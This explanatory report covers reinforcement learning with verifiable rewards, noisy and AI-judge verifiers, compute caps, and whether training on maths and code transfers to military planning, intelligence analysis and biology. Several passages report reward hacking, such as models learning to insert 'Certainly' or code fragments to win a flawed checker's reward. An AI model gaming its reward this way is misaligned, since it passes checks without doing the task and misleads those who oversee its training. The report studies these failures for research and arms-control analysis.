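# Reinforcement learning without cheap verification in military planning, intelligence analysis and biology

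## What is a verifiable reward, and why would a state with limited computing power care?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model by having it attempt problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Developers widely adopted the method in 2024 and 2025, mainly for mathematics and programming, because checking an answer in those fields requires almost no resources.

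Many tasks that governments care about have no such check. No program can grade a military plan, a forecast of what a foreign leadership will do next year, or the design of a laboratory experiment as soon as it is written. Whether reinforcement learning can improve models at these tasks without such a check matters for arms control, because a state that a treaty bars from large training runs might still have enough computing power for some reinforcement learning.

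### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. After pretraining, a model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a mathematical argument, but pretraining favours the likely continuation, which may not be correct.

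Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts without needing examples, a verifier gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. "Verifier" here means whatever decides the reward, whether a program, a person, another model or an experiment. For chatbots, the usual verifier was a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score whole answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a check of whether the answer is correct. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the check returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

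The checks are simple. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3-Base, the company assembled 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers, 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden test cases, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. The training data already included biology, as nearly a third of the science questions, almost 7,000, were on that subject and had a known letter as the answer. Whether a reward is verifiable depends much more on the form of the task than on its subject.

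A program can check an answer without having the correct one stored. For example, a finished Sudoku grid is easy to test against the rules even if nobody has solved the puzzle before. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) used the fact that checking can be easier than solving to produce training material in bulk. They first discarded topics that did not suit rule-based checking, then had a language model write small programs that generate puzzles and mark the solutions. After filtering, they kept 418 kinds of puzzle.

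### One training step in numbers

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same problem with one another, which saves a good deal of memory and computation because it doesn't need the second network.

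Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token in the two correct attempts somewhat more probable in its context and every token in the six wrong ones somewhat less probable. This method is crude because a correct attempt may contain a useless detour, which gets the same +1.73 as the step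 that solved the problem. Over many problems, the useless parts tend to average out. Two further terms in the formula keep each update small and hold the model near a reference version of itself.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the size of the update. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the contrast between the correct and the incorrect attempts. (The proof covers the first step on fresh attempts and sets the two extra terms aside.) For eight attempts the numbers come out like this:

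| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The first row, where all eight attempts fail, matters most for what follows. Every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from it.

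Bay and Yearick give the probability of an uninformative group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. With eight attempts, this probability is about 10% if the model solves the problem one time in four and 92% if it solves it one time in a hundred. If the model never solves the problem, every group is uninformative, whatever its size. In a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% would yield no update at eight attempts, given a small open model's success rates. Larger groups help, but recovering 95% of the ideal learning signal takes 11 attempts on a problem that the model solves half the time, and 69 on one that it solves 5% of the time. Each attempt uses computing power, so a developer with little of it can train on fewer hard problems.

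The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, must therefore succeed at least occasionally. DeepSeek-AI gives the same explanation for its own results. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones. Developers can help a weak model by providing easier problems or worked examples to imitate, but somebody has to supply them. A state that starts from a strong model's weights needs less of this material.

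### A short history

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

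Two months later Lambert and colleagues published Tülu 3, a family of models with open data and code, and coined the name RLVR. They acknowledged that others had already trained models on automatically checked mathematics and on the results of running code. Their gains were modest. The 8-billion-weight model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, and its average over all tests rose by 0.4 points. They also found that the automatic check worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added.

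DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made the method famous. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from the base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and formatting. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts.

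Proofs, which DeepSeek had left out as too hard to mark, have since become one of the best examples of what is possible when checking takes little computing power. An author writes a proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, and a small program verifies each step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a way to spare mathematicians repeated manual checking. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, far more than any referee could read, but one independent checking program accepted all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland,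 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's readable guide to it had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still assumed the central inequality without proving it.

The checks show that the proof is correct but not how Anthropic trained the model, so the case is better evidence for the power of the verifier than for any particular training method. The result also depended on experts having already written the hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording. Without that work, a checker could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

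### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this experience into a rule of thumb. In Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* he starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, Sudoku among them. For others the effort is about equal, as with adding two 900-digit numbers. And for some, checking is the harder part: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

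1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast checking.** Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. **Checking at scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. **Low noise.** The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward.** The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

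The second and third conditions matter because training can involve millions of attempts. If a person had needed ten minutes to mark each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the marking would have taken nearly 890,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. Delay was a problem even for software. DeepSeek-AI reports that it made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, and that R1 improved little on V3 in that area.

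A failure of the fourth condition is harder to notice, because scores can look good while training goes wrong. When no direct check exists, developers use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality they want. The model may then learn to raise the score without raising the quality, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI saw this with its reward model for helpfulness. As training went on, the reward rose while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. The company did not use such reward models for its reasoning tasks, and in the last stage of R1's training it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

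The fifth condition is the least strict. GRPO works with pass-or-fail marks alone, as the eight-attempt example shows, and Wei notes that most benchmarks do not meet this condition. A finer score helps mainly when every attempt fails but some come closer than others.

Verifier's law is a researcher's generalisation, not a theorem, and nobody has defined a unit of verifiability that could be used to test the claim of proportionality. Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that most of these are easy to verify. He adds that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his inference, because if researchers seldom measure progress on tasks that are hard to check, the record of solved benchmarks cannot show that such tasks resist training.

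Easy checking is also not enough by itself. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was as easy to check in early 2025 as in late 2026, but a model could have learned nothing from trying to find one if every attempt failed. The law also concerns only direct training on a task, and skills that a model learns on checkable problems may carry over to others. With those reservations, the law is a useful guide to where reinforcement learning will be cheap, and the five conditions make a good checklist for any proposed reward. Investment can also help a task meet these conditions. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of test cases turns a tedious check into a quick one. DeepSeek produced test cases for more than 7,000 programming-contest problems. A model wrote candidate tests, and the company then used known correct solutions to discard the faulty tests and known wrong solutions to pick the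 ones that caught errors.

### Strong weights under a compute cap

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the computation that a state or company may use to train a model. The natural unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip. Pretraining a leading model takes a great many of these operations, and therefore large numbers of specialised chips, which is why a cap appeals to people who want to slow AI development.

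A state under such a cap may already have the weights of a strong model. It may have downloaded them, since DeepSeek and others publish theirs, or stolen them. Somebody else has then paid for the pretraining, and the state needs to pay only for further training. For the early reasoning models, this took little computing power. DeepSeek-AI puts all of R1's further training at 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 chips. The Tülu 3 run for a 70-billion-weight model took 60 hours on 48 chips. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* used an earlier, higher estimate of about $1 million for R1 and compared it with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining one model.

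Measured in operations, R1's reasoning training also took much less computing than V3-Base's pretraining, though the figures are less certain. A common rule of thumb (six operations per active weight per token) gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining V3-Base, which uses 37 billion of its weights on any one token. For R1's reasoning training, The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports a figure from the research group Epoch AI of about 6 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Even that is probably too high, because completing that many operations in the GPU-hours DeepSeek-AI disclosed would require every chip to run continuously at or above its normal peak speed.

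These numbers come from early in the method's development and don't show how much computation a leading model needs today. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computation for the reasoning training of o3, the successor to o1, as for that of o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that supervised fine-tuning can play a major part in building a reasoning model, which makes it unclear what "reasoning training" should include. A treaty's drafters would face the same ambiguity. Still, the early figures make it plausible that a cap tight enough to rule out pretraining a leading model would allow some useful reinforcement learning, depending on how the treaty counts it.

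The state's results in that room would depend partly on the weights it starts from, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. They would also depend on whether anything can score the tasks it cares about. DeepSeek had far more computing power than it used to train R1, but for tasks without a reliable check it relied on human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It called scaling reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge. Military plans, intelligence assessments and laboratory experiments are mostly tasks of this kind, since each fails several of Wei's conditions. A state interested in them may find that it can pay for the training but has no adequate reward to train on.

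## Why are plans, assessments and experiments hard to check?

Operational planning, intelligence analysis and laboratory biology are hard to check for different reasons, so a substitute reward that works in one field may be useless in another. Operational planners decide how to combine forces, supplies and time to accomplish a military mission. Intelligence analysts judge what another state or group is doing or will do, using incomplete and sometimes false information. Biologists design experiments and interpret the results.

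The table below rates the three fields against the five conditions in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The ratings are rough and apply to whole tasks, such as a complete plan or a written assessment.

| Condition | Operational planning | Intelligence analysis | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Partly. A battle has a result, but a good plan can lose, and officers disagree about what makes a plan good. | Partly. An event happens or it doesn't, but analysts dispute whether the evidence justified the judgement. | Mostly. A yield is a measurable fact, though it may not be the property that matters in use. |
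| Fast checking | No. Months may pass before anyone acts on the plan, if anyone does. | No. Many questions take weeks to years to resolve. | No. Results take hours to weeks, and longer for effects on people. |
| Checking at scale | No. An army can carry out only one plan per operation. | Partly. Many forecasts can wait in parallel, but someone must grade the reasoning. | Partly. Robots run thousands of tests at once, and each uses up materials. |
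| Low noise | No. Weather, luck and the enemy all affect the result. | No. Unlikely events happen, and the truth may stay secret. | Partly. Repeats and controls reduce the noise at a price. |
| Continuous reward | Partly. Losses and time are numbers, but weighing them is a judgement. | Partly. A stated probability can earn a graded score, but an explanation can't. | Often. Yield and cost are numbers. |

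Of the three fields, biology has results that are the easiest to check. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project in which a language model designed mixtures for producing a protein and robots tested them. The researchers measured grams of protein per litre and cost per gram, which rank the mixtures about as clearly as test cases rank programs. Checking the mixtures is hard mostly because the experiments take time and money. For military plans and intelligence assessments, it is often unclear what a perfect verifier would measure.

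### Six obstacles

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. An assessment of whether a government will survive the year can take up to a year to check, and many military plans prepare for a crisis that never happens. A developer can avoid some of this delay by training on old questions whose answers are now known.

A military operation also happens only once, which makes it hard to compare attempts as GRPO requires. If a model writes eight plans for one river crossing, the army can carry out at most one, and nobody finds out how the others would have done. Forecasts and experiments are easier to compare. A developer can score eight forecasts of an election against the single result, and a biologist can run eight designs side by side.

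Plans and intelligence assessments are also hard to check because they involve an adversary who can react, whereas protein mixtures don't react to an experimenter's intentions. An enemy who learns of or guesses a plan will change his own, so a plan that works against one response may fail against another. A proper check has to cover every response he might choose. Analysts face deception, and a correct warning can look like a false alarm if a government acts on it and the attacker backs down.

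Cost matters most in biology, where each check uses materials and machine time. Noise affects all three fields, but it is a bigger problem when there are few outcomes. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and an analyst who accurately gives each of many events a 70% chance should expect about three in ten not to happen.

The last obstacle is disagreement among experts, which exists even for ordinary office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on real tasks from many occupations, with professionals comparing the finished work without knowing who or what produced it. Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. For military plans, *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, responds to this problem by grading a staff's written product on how well it stands up against JP 5-0, the American armed forces' joint doctrine on planning, rather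 than on whether the plan would win. Experts can do this grading without waiting for a war, but a model trained on such grades learns to write plans that are defensible and may not win.

### The parts a program can check

A program can check some parts of the work in each field with very little computation. Suppose a plan has 40 trucks leave at 06:00, drive 240 kilometres at an average of 30 kilometres an hour, and arrive at noon. The drive takes eight hours, so the trucks would arrive at 14:00. If each truck burns half a litre per kilometre, the column needs 4,800 litres of fuel, and a plan that provides 4,000 fails. A program can also check whether a weapon can reach its target or whether two units need the same bridge at the same time.

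In an intelligence assessment, a program can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited report, whether the dates are consistent and whether the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to one. It can't easily tell whether the report was planted to mislead. Even checking the facts can be slow. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. In biology, a program can check the arithmetic in an experiment's design and confirm that the design includes controls.

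These checks catch real errors and are worth using. But they cover only what a plan states, so a plan with correct fuel tables can pass even if it attacks the wrong town. Much of a planner's skill is in working out what matters. The model has to do this in *MA-Bench*, because the input documents describe a situation and leave key judgements implicit.

### The price of 61,000 verdicts

Even a small training run needs many verdicts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights for 60 updates and scored 1,024 responses before each one, for a total of 61,440 verdicts. A run took 2.6 to 3.4 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost roughly $50 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1.

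The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates of what other verifiers would need to produce the same number of verdicts. Several of the estimates depend on assumptions.

| Verifier | Assumptions | Time for 61,440 verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.1 seconds per check; $0.05 per processor-hour (both assumed) | 1.7 processor-hours | About $0.10 |
| Cheap AI judge (Gemma 4 26B) | Measured on medical answers with about 12 criteria each | 8.7 GPU-hours | About $28 |
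| Expensive AI judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | Same answers, one criterion per call | Hours, if the provider allows many calls at once | About $8,200 |
| Panel of three experts | 109 minutes each per response; $50 an hour (assumed) | 335,000 working hours | About $17 million |
| Automated laboratory | 36,000 tests in six months; $10 per test (assumed) | 10 months | About $610,000 |

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures for AI judges and of the training results below. A military plan is longer than a medical answer, so judging it would cost more, but the cheap judge would still be affordable at a hundred times the cost.

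The expert estimate uses a review time that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) takes from *GDPval*. A professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, so reviewing took 27% as long as doing the task. The hourly rate is near the top of the $33 to $55 range that *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives for private tutors, and experienced planners would charge more. The panel would need about 112,000 experts grading at once to keep up with the three-hour training run.

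The laboratory's rate comes from the protein project. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and R&D World reports that the project took six months. The price per test is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the total. The estimate of ten months may also be too optimistic. The training algorithm can't update the model and produce the next batch until it has the scores from the previous one, and the laboratory completed about one round a month. At that pace, 60 updates would take five years, regardless of how many tests each round included.

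People and laboratories can therefore supply far fewer verdicts than reinforcement learning normally uses. A state could use those verdicts to build or test a cheaper verifier. Whether that works depends on how much error the training can tolerate.

### How random error weakens the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Write $r^*$ for the true mark, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is then

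$$E[\text{reward}] = b + (a-b)\,r^*$$

Every attempt's average reward includes the constant $b$, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. This leaves the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, which is $a-b$ instead of the 1 a perfect verifier would give. If the difference is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the model learns nothing. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derived this result for GRPO and tested it by corrupting the marks given to a small model learning to program. The model's accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

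The number of attempts needed grows faster than the signal shrinks, roughly as $1/(a-b)^2$. Each update has a consistent part, proportional to $a-b$, and a random part that depends on which attempts were sampled and how the verifier happened to mark them. Averaging over $n$ attempts reduces the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the consistent part halves, the random part must also halve to keep the ratio between them the same, which takes four times as many attempts.

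If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.7, and training needs about 1/0.7², or roughly two, times as many attempts as with a perfect verifier. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the difference is 0.1 and training needs about 100 times as many attempts. The run of 61,440 attempts would then grow to about 6.1 million, and its three hours on eight GPUs would become more than twelve days, which could use up much of a small computing budget.

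In the earlier group of eight attempts with two correct, the first verifier accepts three attempts on average, of which 1.2 are wrong, and the second accepts 4.2, of which three are wrong. With either verifier, a right answer is still more likely than a wrong one to be rewarded, so learning can continue even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong.

The same square appears in older learning theory. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out a theorem by Angluin and Laird for examples whose labels are wrong with probability $\eta$. The number of examples enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. This is the symmetric case, where $a=1-\eta$ and $b=\eta$, so $a-b=1-2\eta$. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) shows that the number of graders needed for a reliable majority vote grows in the same way, so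 hiring more graders doesn't avoid the problem. For reinforcement learning, the square is a rule of thumb. In Rad and colleagues' equations, which average out the randomness, speed falls only in proportion to $a-b$.

The rule also gives an estimate of how much luck slows training. If good plans succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, then using victory as the reward gives a difference of 0.2, and the model needs about 25 times as many battles as it would with a perfect judge of plans. A similar calculation works for expert disagreement. If one of two pieces of work is truly better and experts err independently, agreement of 71% means that each expert picks the better one about 82% of the time. *GDPval* also had an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. On the same assumptions, the grader picks the better piece about 75% of the time, and 1.7 of its verdicts are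 as informative as one expert's, which makes it good value if the errors really are independent.

Experiments with artificial noise broadly support this tolerance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on short programming problems and inverted all the marks in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score stayed within one point of the 89 out of 100 reached without noise, although the true loss could be as much as about three points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Inverting the marks of single attempts did more harm than inverting whole groups at the same rate.

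In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted marks, although the theory predicted only slower learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family, so the evidence that models tolerate marking errors comes largely from that family.

### Training with cheap AI judges

Artificial noise is more regular than the mistakes of a real judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, tested real AI judges. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and an AI judge decided which criteria an answer met. The researchers screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to use in training, which took more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Three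 leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the trained models and provided the standard for measuring each cheap judge's accuracy.

These are some of the results for the 8-billion-weight model on hard medical questions:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judges | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
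| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |

How often a judge was right was a poor predictor of how well it trained the model. A judge that was right 65% of the time trained the model about as well as one that was right 81% of the time. Across all three subjects, Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less than the reference judges, and the model it trained scored an average of one point out of 100 below the model trained by the best judge tested. The researchers never trained a model with a reference judge, so a more expensive judge might have done better than any they tested.

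LFM2 24B is close to the second worked example. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it accepted about 67% of the criteria that the reference judges considered met and 59% of those they considered unmet, a difference of 0.08. With this judge, the 8-billion-weight model still improved a little. One likely reason is that each answer received a dozen or so verdicts, one per criterion, and some of the errors cancelled out. The smallest model's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03 with the same judge, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

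The Qwen3 8B result is more worrying because this judge halved the model's score despite 77% agreement, and the researchers could not explain why. Anyone choosing a judge by agreement rate would have preferred Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 Next 80B.

The study tested the errors that AI judges naturally make when they apply a given rubric, without separating random mistakes from systematic ones. It didn't test whether the models had learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses. It also couldn't detect mistakes that the cheap and reference judges share, or rubrics that ask for the wrong things. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. In the legal and financial runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every judge, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra length was useful detail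 or padding.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The $1/(a-b)^2$ rule assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed. They do if the errors are random, because nothing the model writes can make an error in its favor more likely. Systematic errors depend on the content of the answer, so the model can change $a$ and $b$ by changing what it writes.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different checking errors affect training. They used sums of decimal numbers and added chosen errors to a perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting right answers in a common format had the same effect, because the model stopped using that format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% in training without added errors. When the word was "python",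 accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model was rewarded for writing pieces of code followed by an arbitrary number and learned to do so.

At first, few answers contained the trigger, so $b$ was low and a test of the checker before training would have found little wrong. As the model learned the trick, which is a form of reward hacking, $b$ rose towards 1 and the checker could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. More attempts would only teach the trick more thoroughly.

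Some systematic errors are less dangerous because the model can't easily produce them at will. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), some faulty programs passed test cases taken from real use, but their share did not grow during training. Wrong answer keys do moderate harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on truly incorrect answers did 8 to 10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Human annotation errors in a database task lowered performance by 5 to 12%. A wrong key repeats the same mistake each time the question comes up, so the error never averages out, which explains the apparent contradiction with the tolerance for noise. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the apparent conflicts in the literature this way and conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an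 error matters more than how often the error occurs.

In these three fields, a verifier's likely errors are mostly systematic. The fuel-and-timing program accepts any plan whose arithmetic is correct, even if the attack is pointless. A grader biased toward confident prose will score it too highly, and a laboratory test that measures brightness will reward anything that glows. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. In mathematics, a second, better checker can do this in minutes. For military plans, trusted experts would have to do it, each spending nearly two hours per plan, though having three experts review each plan in a sample of 500 would take only about 2,700 working hours.

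## How far do gains from mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

A developer who can't get enough verdicts on military plans could train a model on mathematics instead and hope that it also becomes a better planner. Researchers use the word "transfer" for improvement on kinds of tasks left out of training. If transfer were strong, the shortage of verifiers in planning, intelligence and biology would matter much less, because training on easily checked contest problems would improve the model in those fields too.

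Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much of the gain from mathematics and code to carry over to other subjects. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that there is already "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He reasons from the history of pretraining. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had prepared it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. Amodei expects that, as developers add tasks beyond mathematics and code, reinforcement learning will generalize in the same way.

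Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects models to master verifiable tasks and carry many of those skills over to hard-to-verify ones, where they would still do worse. He gave no measurements. Anthropic benefits when people believe him, but he also sees training results that outsiders don't.

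Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19% in the others. Results varied widely between models. One small model trained on mathematics gained 5.1% in that subject and 1.7% in others, while a coding model gained 30% on code and lost 23% in other subjects.

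Because those models came from different developers, Hu and colleagues also trained one 1.5-billion-weight model in three separate ways, using 40,000 problems each time. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and code. *LegalOne* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone improved a model's general reasoning, which surprised its developers.

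### Why the controlled studies disagree

Training on one subject affects another because both use the same weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, express this with a standard approximation. Let $L_j$ be the loss on subject $j$, where lower is better, and let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients, which give the direction of weight change that each subject's training calls for. A small step of size $\eta$ on subject $i$ then changes the loss on subject $j$ as follows:

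$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

Training on one subject improves performance on the other if the two require similar changes, which makes the product $g_i \cdot g_j$ positive, and harms it if they require opposing changes. The formula doesn't favour mathematics as a starting point. In the group's experiments with small models, training on questions about tables raised accuracy in simulation (working out what a program would output without running it) by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable of the six subjects.

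The best case for mathematics comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics alone in two ways: by imitation of a larger model's solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
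|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning puzzles) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught mathematics, but only imitation damaged other skills. One reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which keeps it close to what it already does. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity on mathematics problems less than half as much as imitation did. The words that reinforcement learning made more likely were often connectives such as "But" and "So".

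The planning score rose sharply under reinforcement learning and even more under imitation, which suggests that the base model had mostly failed to answer in the expected form. The gain may therefore be weaker evidence for military use than it appears. This one test, ACPBench, also dominates the group's summary figure, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. The group reports about 80% for reasoning tasks. Recalculated from the same scores without ACPBench, the figure is about 15%. In medicine, the subject in the table furthest from mathematics and code, the gain was 2.6 points.

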